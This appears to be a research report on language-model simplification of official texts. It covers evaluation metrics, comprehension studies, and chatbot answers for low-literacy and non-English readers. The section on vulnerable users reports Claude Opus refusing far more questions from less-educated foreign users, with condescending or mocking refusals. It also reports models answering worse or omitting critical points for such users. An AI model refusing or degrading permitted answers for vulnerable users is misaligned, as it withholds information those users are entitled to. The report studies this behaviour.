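Seeger tried two longer prompts on one of the texts. When the prompt mentioned a reader with a disability, the result grew from 299 tokens to 345. When it listed the FALC rules, the result grew to 488. Both versions restored the missing information, but neither added the explanations that a FALC text needs. ChatGPT also kept large numbers and percentages despite the rules against them, though keeping them would be useful in a text about income limits.

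Schomacker and colleagues assembled a much larger collection of official texts. As Schomacker, Tinman and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Easy Language Translation*, explain, their corpus ELGEPA pairs official documents from all the German states and their capitals with versions in Easy Language. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, small enough for an authority to run on its own computers, did better than GPT-4o. It scored 41 on SARI, a measure with a maximum of 100:

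SARI = (*K* + *A* + *D*) / 3

*K*, *A* and *D* measure how closely the words that the model kept, added and deleted match a human writer's choices. The score rewards a model for editing as a professional would, but it drops very little if the model replaces "also" with "only", even though this changes the meaning.

The scoring in CLEARS, the Spanish competition that Plaza and colleagues entered, has the same weakness. Experts had adapted 3,000 municipal news articles, and the organisers used 900 of them to test the teams' systems. Half of the similarity score compares word counts using the cosine formula. "You do not have to repay the money" has eight different words, and "You do have to repay the money" has seven, all of which appear in the first sentence. Their cosine is therefore 7 / (√8 × √7) = 0.94, only 0.06 below a perfect match, although removing "not" reverses the rule. The other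 half of the score compares vectors that represent meaning. This comparison may reflect the change better, but it is not a fact check either.

The organisers ranked the systems both for similarity to the experts' versions and for readability. Of the five teams listed, the top team in each ranking came last in the other. An authority that chose a system by either ranking would not know how many dates or conditions the system got wrong.

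Asking people for an overall judgement does not solve the problem. Ledoyen and colleagues had three trained language students rate machine-written FALC texts on 36 criteria. Their agreement was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. It is much easier to agree on whether a text still contains the deadline.

### One rule, fact by fact

This invented notice has an exception and a deadline:

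> Households with a gross monthly income of €2,400 or less can apply for a heating supplement of up to €300. People who receive a training grant are not eligible unless a child under 18 lives with them. The application must reach the housing office by 30 November. If the office asks for further documents, applicants must provide them within 14 days, or the office will reject the application. People with questions can call 555-0142.

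A model might plausibly simplify it like this. The text is also invented, but each error in it resembles those that researchers have found:

> You can get 300 euros for heating.
> Your household must have 2,400 euros a month or less.
> Do you get a training grant? A training grant is a loan for students.
> Then you cannot get the money for heating.
> Send your application to the housing office by 30 November.
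> The office may ask you for more papers. You should send them within 14 days.
> The office will help you with the form.

| Fact in the notice | In the simplified version |
|---|---|
| The income limit is €2,400 a month for the household | Kept |
| Income before tax counts | Lost |
| The supplement is up to €300 | Changed to exactly €300 |
| People with a training grant are not eligible | Kept |
| They are eligible if a child under 18 lives with them | Lost |
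| The application must arrive by 30 November | Changed: readers only have to send it by then |
| Applicants must provide further documents within 14 days | Changed from "must" to "should" |
| Otherwise the office will reject the application | Lost |
| The telephone number for questions is 555-0142 | Lost |

The simplified version keeps only two of the nine facts unchanged. It also adds two new claims, that a training grant is a loan and that the office helps with the form. Both amounts, the date and the 14 days are still there, so someone quickly comparing the figures would probably miss most of the changes.

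Each error affects different readers. A household with €2,600 before tax and €2,100 after it will apply and be rejected. Someone who posts the form on 30 November will miss the deadline. A student with a child will not apply. Suppose 10,000 people read the page and 200 of them are parents with a training grant who meet the income limit. If half of these parents believe the simplified version, 100 households lose up to €300 each, or up to €30,000 in total. The other 9,800 readers would have no reason to complain about the missing exception.

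A simplified text can keep the exception if it has room for two more lines:

> Does a child under 18 live with you?
> Then you can get the money even if you get a training grant.

### Frequent errors and dangerous ones

| Kind of error | Example from the studies | How common | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted condition or detail | A parental bonus without the rule on the other parent's work | 26% of accuracy errors in the German health texts; all seven French texts lacked information | People claim wrongly or fail to claim |
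| Altered obligation or right | "Keep the hot brew away from children" became "Children should not do this alone" | No separate count; the German researchers class this example among errors of suitability for the readers, of which they found 777 in 120 texts | People break a rule or give up a right |
| Added claim | Advice to search the internet for more information | About 1.4 hallucinations per health article in two systems | People rely on help or a right that does not exist |
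| Wrong term or explanation | "Severe visual impairment" became "poor eyesight" | 91 wrong explanations and 837 wrong terms in 120 texts | People misjudge whether a rule covers them |
| Lost contact or deadline | None reported | Unknown | People act too late or cannot ask |

The last row shows the largest gap in the evidence. The German annotators marked only four passages for errors in dates or times, all involving the articles' publication dates, and later dropped the category. Health articles contain few deadlines, so this result doesn't show whether models get dates right in tax or benefit notices. The 2023 study used official texts, but it recorded only whether each one contained an error, not what kind.

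How often a type of error occurs is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. The annotators found almost as many linguistic errors (2,838) as accuracy errors. Many of the linguistic errors were misplaced hyphens or awkward links between sentences, which make a text harder to read but seldom change what the reader does. The annotators did not rate severity, so leaving a painkiller out of a list and leaving out a "not" each count as one error.

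The most dangerous errors in a simplified official text change who may claim, what someone must do or by when, in a sentence that still reads well. Omitted conditions are both common and dangerous. The harm from added claims is less predictable, because an invented offer of help wastes a phone call, while an invented entitlement can lead someone to spend money they will not receive. Added claims may also come in clusters. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) describes a program for detecting unfaithful additions in simplified medical texts that uses their tendency to follow one another.

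### Simplexity, or what human writers leave out

Official guidance departed from the law long before language models existed. *Simplexity* (2017), by the American law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, gave this a name. Simplexity occurs when a government explains complex law in clear and simple terms without pointing out the complexity or changing the law to reduce it. Blank and Osofsky studied the publications of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Taxpayers who follow such a publication may fill out their return in a way that does not accord with the law, as Osofsky explains in the University of Miami's *Smart Takes* (2016).

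In work on US tax law, Cauble (2019) describes how the IRS might omit details, caveats and exceptions to keep its publications short. These omissions can introduce errors. According to Blank and Osofsky, some simplified explanations benefit the government and others benefit taxpayers.

Even a careful writer can easily change a rule when simplifying a text. In *LengClaro2023*, Agüera-Marco and Gonzalez-Dios (2025) simplified seven pages of Spain's social security website by hand. For one version, they followed a program that flags problems such as long sentences. The page on the minimum income benefit contained a sentence of about 170 words on people who also receive a pension. The original rule limits the benefit to at most the difference between the guaranteed income and the pension, but the simplified version sets the benefit at exactly that difference.

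If the guaranteed income were €700 and the pension €500, the payment would be at most €200 under the original but exactly €200 under the simplified version. If another rule reduced the payment to €150, only the original would still be correct. This simplification, made without a language model, contains the same error as changing "up to €300" to "€300" in the heating notice.

Therefore, not every difference between a simplified text and the law should count against the model. Certified FALC versions also leave things out. In the first sentence of the foreign ministry's text, both the human writer and ChatGPT dropped the statement that the ministry promotes French interests "in all areas", and ChatGPT also dropped the ministry's work in international organisations. A fair test would count the errors and omissions in human and machine versions of the same official texts by the same rules, but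 the studies above counted errors only in the machine versions.

Human writers, however, can decide which exception to omit and explain the decision to a lawyer or colleague. The omissions that Deilen and colleagues found towards the end of the SUMM AI texts followed no recognisable rule. A model may also start from a page that already leaves out a rare exception and then remove a common one.

Blank and Osofsky (2022) argue in *Simplicity Lost* that simplexity helps the IRS to communicate but gives people without expert advisers a less reliable version of the law. A wealthy taxpayer's accountant can look up an exception that a leaflet leaves out, while someone who depends on the leaflet does not know that the exception exists. In a later book chapter, *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) extend the argument to automated legal guidance, which they say inherently relies on simplexity.

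Legislators could remove the problem by simplifying the law itself. If the heating supplement were open to everyone below the income limit, the notice would not have to mention the exclusion of people with training grants or the exception for parents. The American experience is discouraging, because a 1998 law required the IRS to report to Congress every year on what makes the tax system complex, but the agency has not met this obligation since the early 2000s.

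Writers who cannot change the law can at least tell readers that the simplified text leaves something out. For the heating supplement, a short note would be enough: "There are exceptions for parents. Please call us." A student with a child would then have a reason to ask, as long as the text still includes the telephone number.

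## Whether simplified texts are easier to understand

Readers may not understand a text even if it keeps every condition of a rule. Researchers check for this by calculating a readability score from the text, asking people how easy they find it, or testing them with questions about its content. The same text can do well by one method and badly by another.

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, applied all three methods to summaries of medical research. They took 50 research abstracts, each with a plain-language summary by a human writer, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each from different prompts. They recruited 150 people online to read the summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4's summaries scored as easier than the human ones on three readability formulas. The readers rated both about equally simple,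 coherent and accurate, but they answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading a human summary. When the prompt told GPT-4 to put simplicity first, its summaries got the lowest ratings for simplicity.

In other comparisons, language models did as well as human writers or better. According to Neuroscience News, a study by Markowitz found that the public understood scientific papers better from GPT-4's summaries than from human-written ones. *ReLay* (2026) cites work in which summaries by language models matched or occasionally beat human ones on readability and informativeness. Results may differ between studies partly because a practised plain-language writer is harder to beat than a scientist who has to add a summary to a paper.

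### What a readability formula measures

The best-known formula is the Flesch reading ease score, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948 for English:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Most texts score between 0 and 100, and a higher score means an easier text. The formula rates texts with longer sentences and longer words as more difficult, regardless of what the words mean.

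The table applies it to an invented rule about a heating supplement that excludes everyone with a training grant.

| Version | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You can get the money for heating if your income is low, unless you receive a training grant. | 18 | 1 | 24 | 75.8 | Yes |
| You can get the money for heating if your income is low. | 12 | 1 | 15 | 88.9 | No |
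| You can get the money for heating if your income is low. But you cannot get it if you have a training grant. | 23 | 2 | 28 | 92.2 | Yes |
| You can get the money for heating if your income is low. But you can get it if you have a training grant. | 23 | 2 | 27 | 95.8 | No |

For the top row, the calculation is 206.835 − 1.015 × 18 − 84.6 × 24/18 = 75.8. Deleting the exception raises the score by 13 points, but the text then wrongly implies that people covered by the exception can get the money. Splitting the sentence and keeping the exception raises the score even more. The text that states the opposite of the rule scores highest, because "can" has one syllable fewer than "cannot".

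Deleting an exception can also lower the score. "People who receive a training grant are not eligible unless a child under 18 lives with them" scores 60.2. Without the exception for parents, it scores 56.7, because the deleted words are mostly short.

Holanda, Magalhães and colleagues encountered a similar problem in *Simplifying Administrative Texts for Plain Language using LLM*. They had 11 language models simplify ten public notices from a Brazilian university and scored the results with a Portuguese version of the formula. The originals averaged 51.5, and the versions by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 74.3. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, had the highest average, 76.9, even though in seven of the ten notices it produced faulty output, such as unintelligible text, a repetition of the prompt or several paragraphs in English.

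The Spanish competition CLEARS used a Spanish version of the formula to score readability. Fernández and Díaz, who took part, consider the formula insufficient in their paper *Integrating Linguistic Knowledge into Prompting Strategies for Spanish Text Simplification*. They also find it odd that the organisers used it for both plain language and Easy Language, which follow different rules.

### Similarity and predictability

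Similarity measures compare the simplified text with the original or with a professional's version. Some, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the sequences of words that two texts share. Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Losing a "not" hardly changes this distance, just as it hardly changes the word counts in CLEARS. In the table above, turning "you cannot get it" into "you can get it" takes three deletions among 108 characters, a distance of about 3%.

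*AI vs. Human* (Russodivito, Ganfi and colleagues, 2024) compared simplifications of eight Italian administrative documents by two linguists and four language models. On the Gulpease index, an Italian readability formula, the originals scored 44, the linguists' versions 50 and 51, and GPT-4's version 51. But GPT-4 changed the text much more, with an edit distance from the originals of 52%, against 36% and 29% for the linguists. No readers took part, so the study can't show whether the extra rewriting helped or misled them.

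Another approach uses a language model to measure how predictable each word is. The measure is called surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

Surprisal measures how unpredictable a word is to a language model, given everything before it. A word to which the model gives a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Research on reading links unpredictable words with greater mental effort, so editors can use high surprisal to find difficult passages that a syllable count would miss.

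Surprisal, which measures how hard a word is for a language model to predict, can be a misleading guide to how easy an official text is to understand. *Glitter* (Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková, 2025) describes a program that colours each word of an administrative text by its surprisal. Phrases such as "within the prescribed time limits" were easy for the underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-2, to predict because its training data included so many legal texts. Ordinary readers haven't read as many and may struggle with the same phrases. Dates and amounts are hard to predict, but readers need them, so deleting "30 November" from a notice would make it less useful even though the text would become more predictable.

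Guo and colleagues checked whether ten automatic measures could predict how well people answered the comprehension questions. Only one, QAEval, did so reliably. It generates questions from a reference text and tests whether a program can answer them from the simplified version. This could reveal that the simplified version leaves out an exception, if one of the questions covers it. BLEU, ROUGE and SARI, the measures based on shared words, did not predict comprehension.

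### What readers say

Readers can judge things that readability formulas don't measure, such as layout, tone and whether a text helps them find what they need. Holanda and colleagues asked three teachers and two students at the university to compare two of the original notices with versions by Phi-4, the open model with the best readability scores. For the longer notice, four of the five called the new version slightly clearer and one called it much clearer. For the shorter notice, two called the new version much clearer, two called it slightly clearer and one saw no significant difference.

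The readers mentioned faster understanding and a lower risk of misinterpretation as benefits. They also saw a risk that the model might leave out specific details and that a reader might think the original was no longer necessary. Several wanted a summary with the most important information at the top, which a sentence-by-sentence simplification does not provide.

Both students considered the two simplified notices ready to publish alongside the originals. None of the teachers fully agreed, and one who often works on such notices found a false sentence in the simplified version of the second notice. The same teacher also found an error in an original notice after reading the simplified version. Five people are too few for percentages, but the pattern is plausible, because students can find a notice clear without knowing enough about what it should say to spot a false sentence.

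In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from scientific and technical fields found the machine's version easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgements. These judgements do not measure whether the readers understood the text correctly.

### Google's experiment with 4,563 readers

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest comprehension experiments. The researchers, all at Google, built a system on Gemini 1.5 Flash to simplify texts without losing information. Other Gemini models scored its output for readability and fidelity and improved the prompt over 824 rounds. The fidelity score penalised an invented false claim twice as heavily as a missing claim, with weights of 4 and 2.

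The participants, 4,563 adults from a survey platform, read short texts from one of six subject areas. The law texts included housing documents and contracts, and the finance texts covered subjects such as tax and employment. The researchers randomly assigned people to the original text, the simplified text or both. Participants answered two multiple-choice questions about each text, each with five options, and only some could look back at the text while answering. The researchers had written the questions before seeing the simplified versions, so they could not tailor them to what the model had kept.

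Among people who could look back at the text, those who read the original answered 44.3% of the questions correctly and those who read the simplified version answered 48.2% correctly, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was about the same for people who could not look back.

Some correct answers were lucky guesses. If people either know the answer or guess at random, the share who know it is:

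*k* = (*c* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

Here *c* is the share of correct answers and *g* is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.2 with five options. By this calculation, the share of questions that readers knew the answer to rose from 30% to 35% with the simplified text, which still left almost two in three that they did not know. Guidroz and colleagues note that people on a paid survey platform may hurry, which would lower the scores in every group. Someone reading about their own benefits would probably take more care.

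The gain varied a lot by subject:

| Subject | Gain in correct answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical research articles | 14.6 |
| Finance | 5.5 |
| Aerospace and computer science | 3.8 |
| Law | 3.5 |
| All six subjects | 3.9 |

Given the overall average, the gains in the four subjects listed imply that readers did slightly worse with the simplified texts in the other two, biology and literature, taken together. The confidence interval for law, the subject closest to official information, probably includes zero, although Guidroz and colleagues describe the gain as significant. The interval for medical articles extends about 6 points either way, and law had nearly the same number of participants and questions, so its interval is probably about as wide.

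Readers' confidence in their answers rose by 0.24 points on a five-point scale, and their ratings of how easy the task was rose by 0.33 points. Both increases were statistically significant for legal texts. Greater confidence helps readers who have understood the rule, but it gives those who have misunderstood it less reason to call the office and ask.

### Dutch government letters

*Clearer Governmental Communication* (Beks van Raaij, Podoynitsyna and Kolkman, 2024) tested letters from Dutch public bodies. Earlier researchers had picked out the six most difficult of 200 letters, and the study used the three about care. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) turned each letter into bullet points and then wrote an easy text from them, because the team had found that this intermediate step preserved important information better.

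In early 2023, 72 volunteers each read three letters, some in the original and some in the simplified version, and answered questions about what each letter meant and what they would have to do. With the simplified letters, they got over 20% more of the questions about meaning right and 19% more of those about action, averaging above 90% on both. The increases may be in percentage points or relative to the original scores, but either way readers of the original letters got roughly 70% to 75% right.

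The Dutch readability formula LiNT rated four of the six simplified letters as harder than the originals, including at least two of the three in the trial, even though readers understood all three better than the originals. An authority that relied on LiNT would have rejected most of the simplified letters.

This result is much more encouraging than Google's, but the two are hard to compare. The Dutch team chose exceptionally difficult letters, which left more room for improvement, and may have asked easier questions. The team also restored any contact details that ChatGPT had changed, gave all versions the same layout, and had a legal expert confirm that the important legal information was still there. The trial therefore shows what a checked draft can achieve. An unchecked draft with a wrong telephone number might have scored just as well on most of the questions and still left readers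 unable to reach the office.

### Readers with intellectual disabilities

Few people in these experiments had serious trouble reading. Google excluded anyone who did not use English as a main language. Of the rest, 86% were very or extremely confident with complex written English, and at most 3% had not finished secondary school. The Dutch volunteers varied in education, but they were recruited online. The researchers recommend including more people with little education or a reading disability.

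*Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues, 2024) tested simplified texts with one of the groups Easy Language is intended for. The study compared 18 adults with intellectual disabilities, recruited in Austria, with 18 people without, mostly current or former students. Everyone read 12 German texts on a tablet, each in one of three versions: the original, a professional simplification or a machine simplification. The machine simplifications came from an older, specially trained model, and current language models would probably do better.

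The adults with intellectual disabilities answered 47.5% of the questions correctly, and the comparison group 92.8%. Each question had four options, so the formula for guessing gives about 30% and 90% known answers. The two groups also responded differently to the versions:

| | Adults with intellectual disabilities | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Professional simplification | Easiest to understand, but by an uncertain margin | Clearly easier to understand than the original |
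| Machine simplification | Between the original and the professional version | Slightly harder to understand than the original |
| Opinion of the machine simplification | Slightly easier than the original | No easier than the original |

In the comparison group, the professional version multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.2 to 5. The range is wide partly because everyone in that group got about half of the questions right.

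Even these results overstate how well the machine's texts inform citizens. The machine had deleted the information needed to answer 9 of the 48 questions, and the researchers excluded those questions when they analysed its texts because they wanted to measure how understandable the remaining content was. For a citizen who needs the missing information, the text has also failed.

Ratings were the least reliable measure for the participants with disabilities. Some skimmed or skipped texts, with apparent reading speeds of thousands of words per minute, but still rated how hard the texts were. An authority that collects only ratings, for example by asking readers to tap a smiling face, may therefore learn little about whether these readers understood.

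Simpler wording may not be enough on its own. Buell et al. (2019) gave 60 adults with intellectual disabilities health information in simple or complex language, with or without support from another person. Neither the wording nor the support made a significant difference to understanding. However, with 30 people on each side of a comparison, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 × √(2/30) = 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large, so this trial could have missed a smaller benefit. In a later analysis of the same data, people with support understood the simple text better than the complex one. This is weaker evidence because it was one of several comparisons, but it suggests that easy text may work best when someone also explains it.

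### How far the results carry over

In Google's experiment, the improvement tended to be larger on questions that few people had answered correctly from the original. This suggests that weak readers could gain more than average, but they may struggle for different reasons than good readers facing a hard question. One definition is enough for a fluent reader who doesn't know the word "emphysema", but someone who needs most of their attention to decode the text may lose track of its meaning before reaching the definition, and explaining every term makes the text longer.

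The Austrian experiment gives a more direct reason for caution, because students and people with intellectual disabilities disagreed about whether the machine-generated texts were easier than the originals. A good result with general readers can justify a trial with weak readers, but it doesn't show that they will benefit. The result probably carries over best to people who differ from the participants only in reading speed, such as a nurse who is still learning the language but already knows what a tax return is. It is much weaker evidence about people who also need an explanation of what an income limit is.

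The rules of Easy Language do not fill this gap, because there is also a "notable scarcity" of studies on whether they work, according to Bott and colleagues. Säuberli and colleagues cite an experiment by Bock and Lange in which 28 people with intellectual disabilities had hardly any trouble with negation, which the German guide tells writers to avoid. If that result holds more widely, these readers may easily understand a sentence like "You cannot get the money if you have a training grant".

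## How people with limited literacy fare with a chatbot

Getting information from a chatbot takes more than reading a simplified text, because people have to write a question, read the answer, judge whether it is right and, if they doubt it, follow a link to an official page. Someone with limited literacy can get stuck at any of these steps. Few researchers have watched such people use a chatbot. Most have tested how models respond to questions written in the style of these users, which shows what answers the users might get but not how they would interpret them.

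### Putting the question in writing

Language models handle broken grammar fairly well. In *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool* (2026), a small study of migrant workers, four participants with limited English wrote short, fragmentary messages to a chatbot and found its replies relevant. Three participants at first found it hard to write detailed messages in English, and one did not know some of the words in the replies. The chatbot offered emotional support, so the study did not test whether it would give official information, such as a deadline, correctly.

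Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, had one model rewrite medical exam questions in the style of different users, from people with low literacy to college graduates, and measured how accurately another, GPT-5.4-mini, answered them. It got 82.4% right in the low-literacy wording and 83.4%, its best result, on the original questions with added instructions to reason systematically. Only these two styles differed significantly from each other. When a program first rewrote every question in a clear standard form, no significant difference remained.

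A gap of one percentage point is small, but the test made things easier for poor writers by keeping every medical fact in the rewritten questions. People who find writing hard probably leave some facts out. A mother who types "free nursery how" has not mentioned her child's age, her job or the part of the UK she lives in, and a program that rewrites her question cannot supply those details.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) measured how the quality of a request relates to the quality of the response. They had a model translate real Chinese requests into English of varying quality, and 34 open models responded to a sample of 5,000. One language model scored the requests from 1 to 4 on qualities such as content, vocabulary and spelling, and another scored the responses from 1 to 5. Each extra point on one quality of the request was associated with a response score 0.04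 to 0.14 points higher. The difference in response scores between requests with the lowest and highest scores on that quality would therefore be 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, responses from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

The models did not copy spelling mistakes from the requests, but their responses tended to reflect a request's thin content and poor vocabulary. All the tasks involved writing, such as drafting or editing, so the figures may not apply to questions about benefits.

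### Whether models give these users worse answers

A model might also give worse answers because of what it has been told about the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of an imagined user before multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 all did significantly worse when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English, and users who were both fared worst.

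Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Claude Opus refused to answer almost 11% of questions when they came with a biography of a less educated foreign user, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. They judged about 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking. In one, it said the terminology seemed to be outside the user's experience in a small village, although it answered the same kind of question for other users. The researchers acknowledge that their biographies, most of them written by a language model, were caricatures and may have exaggerated the effect.

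These models are now more than two years old. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) comes closest to repeating this work with newer ones. Five inexpensive models answered questions about 100 everyday decisions on health, money, law and safety. Each decision had a list of two or three critical points that the answer should contain. Two other language models checked the answers, and a point counted as missing only if both found it missing.

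Some of the models' saved notes about the user included a label: English as a second language, left school at 15, low income or dyslexia. The labels made little difference. The largest effect was on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which left out a critical point 8 percentage points more often for people with English as a second language and 7 points more often for people with dyslexia. Leaving school at 15 had no clear effect on any model. The two experiments differ too much to show that the problem has gone away. Cahyono used one-line labels instead of biographies and counted omissions instead of wrong choices.

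Asking for simplicity had a much larger effect. The table shows how often an answer left out at least one critical point, with and without the words "Please keep it simple" in the question.

| Model | No request | "Please keep it simple" | With the request, and no sign that anything was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 51% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 26% | 22% |
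| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 25% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 13% | 12% |

People who read with difficulty have the best reason to ask for a simple answer, so they are likely to be the most affected when simple answers leave out information. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, found a similar pattern even when the user did not explicitly ask for simplicity. They worded 60 health questions in different ways, and five models gave less complete answers with fewer concrete next steps when the wording suggested that the user knew little about health. Two medically trained researchers checked 230 of the answers and found no factual errors, so this disadvantage would not show up in a test for false statements alone.

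It is less clear how much harm the omissions do. When Cahyono had a language model play the user and make a plan from each answer, 20% to 23% of the plans were harmful or uninformed in every condition. The model could fill many gaps from its own knowledge. A person who asks about a rule because they do not know it lacks that knowledge, but nobody has yet repeated the test with human readers.

### Answers in English and Spanish

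Many people with limited literacy in the national language read well in another one, and a chatbot that answers in that language could remove their main obstacle. Before the US elections of November 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, examined whether they get the same information as people who ask in the national language.

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, collected 2,400 answers from six general chatbots in June 2026. For each of ten states, they asked 15 ordinary questions about voting and 5 loaded ones that contained a disputed claim, once in English and once in Spanish. Analysts compared the 1,800 answers to ordinary questions with reference answers based on official sources.

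| Answers to ordinary questions | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Right at the core, but incomplete or unclear | 16% | about 27% |
| Outdated or wrong | 12% | 18% |

About two thirds of the decline came from incomplete answers. Some, for example, left out a deadline or did not mention that voters without the required identification can cast a provisional ballot, which officials count after confirming that the person is eligible to vote. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so length does not explain the gap. Literal translation also caused confusion between polling places and county election offices. On the simple question of whether people can vote by mail, only 42% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, 35 percentage points lower than in English.

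The overall gap is too large to be due to chance. With 900 answers in each language, and treating them as independent, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29 / 900 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 900) = 0.044

The gap is 16 percentage points, give or take about 4. Results for single models are less certain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, but with 150 answers per language the margin is about 8 points, so it may have done equally well in both languages. Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%, which is well beyond the margin. ISD chose states with recent changes or disputes over their election rules, so the error rates are probably higher than for the country as a whole.

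The models probably understood the Spanish questions, since *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) found that models consistently did better on comprehension in Spanish than in English. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models on 433 questions in Persian and English and found no significant overall difference between the languages, although individual answers often changed from right to wrong or the reverse. However, marking exam answers right or wrong does not show whether an explanation leaves out an exception, and missing exceptions made up most of what Spanish speakers lost.

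These were general chatbots with web search, not government ones. A government chatbot that uses the same official passages for every language might have a smaller gap, but its operator would have to test whether its answers are complete in each language.

### Reading and judging the answer

Chatbot answers tend to be long, as the British benchmark showed, and weak readers need about 50% more time for each sentence. Shortening the answers may not be enough. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) examined more than 84,000 real conversations and found that neither length nor readability alone explained where people had difficulty. Difficulty depended on what people were trying to do and on how several features of an answer combined. A short answer with an unfamiliar term and two conditions can be harder to understand than a longer one that explains them one at a time.

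Once people have read an answer, they have to decide whether to believe it. The designers of GOV.UK Chat report in *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that some users held mistaken beliefs about this:

- Answers could not be wrong, because the information came from GOV.UK.
- Answers would be wrong only if the users themselves had made a mistake in asking.
- If an answer did contain an error, they would spot it.

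The first belief is reasonable for someone who knows only the website, where officials are responsible for every page. It misleads people when they use a chatbot, because the model writes a new text from those pages. The second belief may especially harm people who are unsure of their writing, since they may blame their own wording for a strange answer instead of questioning the answer.

The designers first put a short warning on the start page, then moved it to a separate page headed "before you start". Neither worked well enough, so they replaced the warning with a series of messages in the chat window, spaced so that users can read each before the next arrives. The messages explain that a language model can present false information confidently, and that this is a general weakness of the technology. Users then choose between "I understand" and "tell me more". The designers also gave the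 chatbot a different look from the rest of the site, to signal that it was experimental and more informal. In tests, users took GOV.UK's crown logo as a sign that the tool was trustworthy.

After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that answers could be inaccurate. This was a much higher share than in earlier tests, although the researchers had asked about it slightly differently then. About one in five still did not know, and the published result does not show how people with limited literacy did. They also have to read the warning, and messages timed for an average reader may appear too fast for them.

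Jamie Dixon of Wirral Council objected in a comment on the designers' post that most of the effort seemed to go into explaining why the product was not good enough. The lead designer replied that accuracy had steadily improved and that testing in the open would reveal the remaining faults. Both have a point. Better accuracy protects everyone, including people who skip the warning, but an authority can hardly omit the warning while some answers are still wrong. Even users who understand the warning cannot tell from it which answers contain errors.

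### Checking a source that is hard to read

The links that GOV.UK Chat gives with each answer are a safeguard for fluent readers, but they lead people with limited literacy back to the pages they could not cope with. Checking an answer is also harder than reading the page, because the user has to open the page, find the right passage, understand it and notice any difference from the answer.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot's answer leaves out an income limit stated on the page it links to. Of 100 fluent readers, 50 open the link, and 40 of those find the limit. Of 100 weak readers, 25 open the link, and 5 of those find the limit. If the authority counts the link as its main protection against errors, it will overestimate how safe the chatbot is for weak readers, who depend on it most.

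Speakers of languages other than English may not get a link at all. In ISD's study, roughly 3% of English answers to loaded questions had no linked source, compared with one in six in Spanish. Answers referred users to official sources 81% of the time in English and 69% in Spanish. The States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about voting and found that fewer than half directed people to their state's official election website. Even when Spanish speakers reach an official page, it may be in English.

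Designers can make a chatbot's answers easier to check. The chatbot could display the exact sentence from the official page beside its answer, so that users don't have to search for it. It could link to a version in plain language or Easy Language if a person has checked one. It could also offer a telephone number for confirming the answer, which is the only one of these options that would help someone who can barely read.

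### Speaking instead of typing

With speech, people can use a chatbot without typing or reading. *Bridging the Cognitive Gap* (2026) describes a community chatbot for older people. Its designers added a voice-input button, and a "readout" button on each answer, after residents found it hard to type on a touchscreen and read long replies. Speech does not make the content simpler, and a listener cannot glance back at an earlier sentence to check a condition. An answer that works on a screen may therefore be too long to read aloud.

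The most thorough test of speech input comes from India, where more than half of the women in the poorest fifth of households cannot read at all. Dalmia, Midha and Doshi (2026), in *FormBharo*, built a telephone agent that enrols low-income mothers in a health programme. At present, health workers fill out the form with one woman at a time. In the new system, the woman has a conversation in Hindi:

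1. A speech-recognition program converts her words into text.
2. A language model picks out the answers, such as her name or the month of her pregnancy.
3. A program with fixed rules checks them, for example that a telephone number has ten digits, and selects the next question.
4. A second language model words the question, and a synthetic voice reads it out.

The researchers tested the system on 960 simulated calls, assembled from recordings of five women speaking in quiet and noisy surroundings, near the microphone and far from it. With perfect transcripts, several models filled in nearly every field correctly. With real speech recognition, the best combination of speech recognizer and language model got 93% of the fields right. The worst scored about 41 percentage points below the more than 99% that its language model had reached with perfect transcripts. An authority therefore has to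 test the whole system, because components that do well separately can do badly together.

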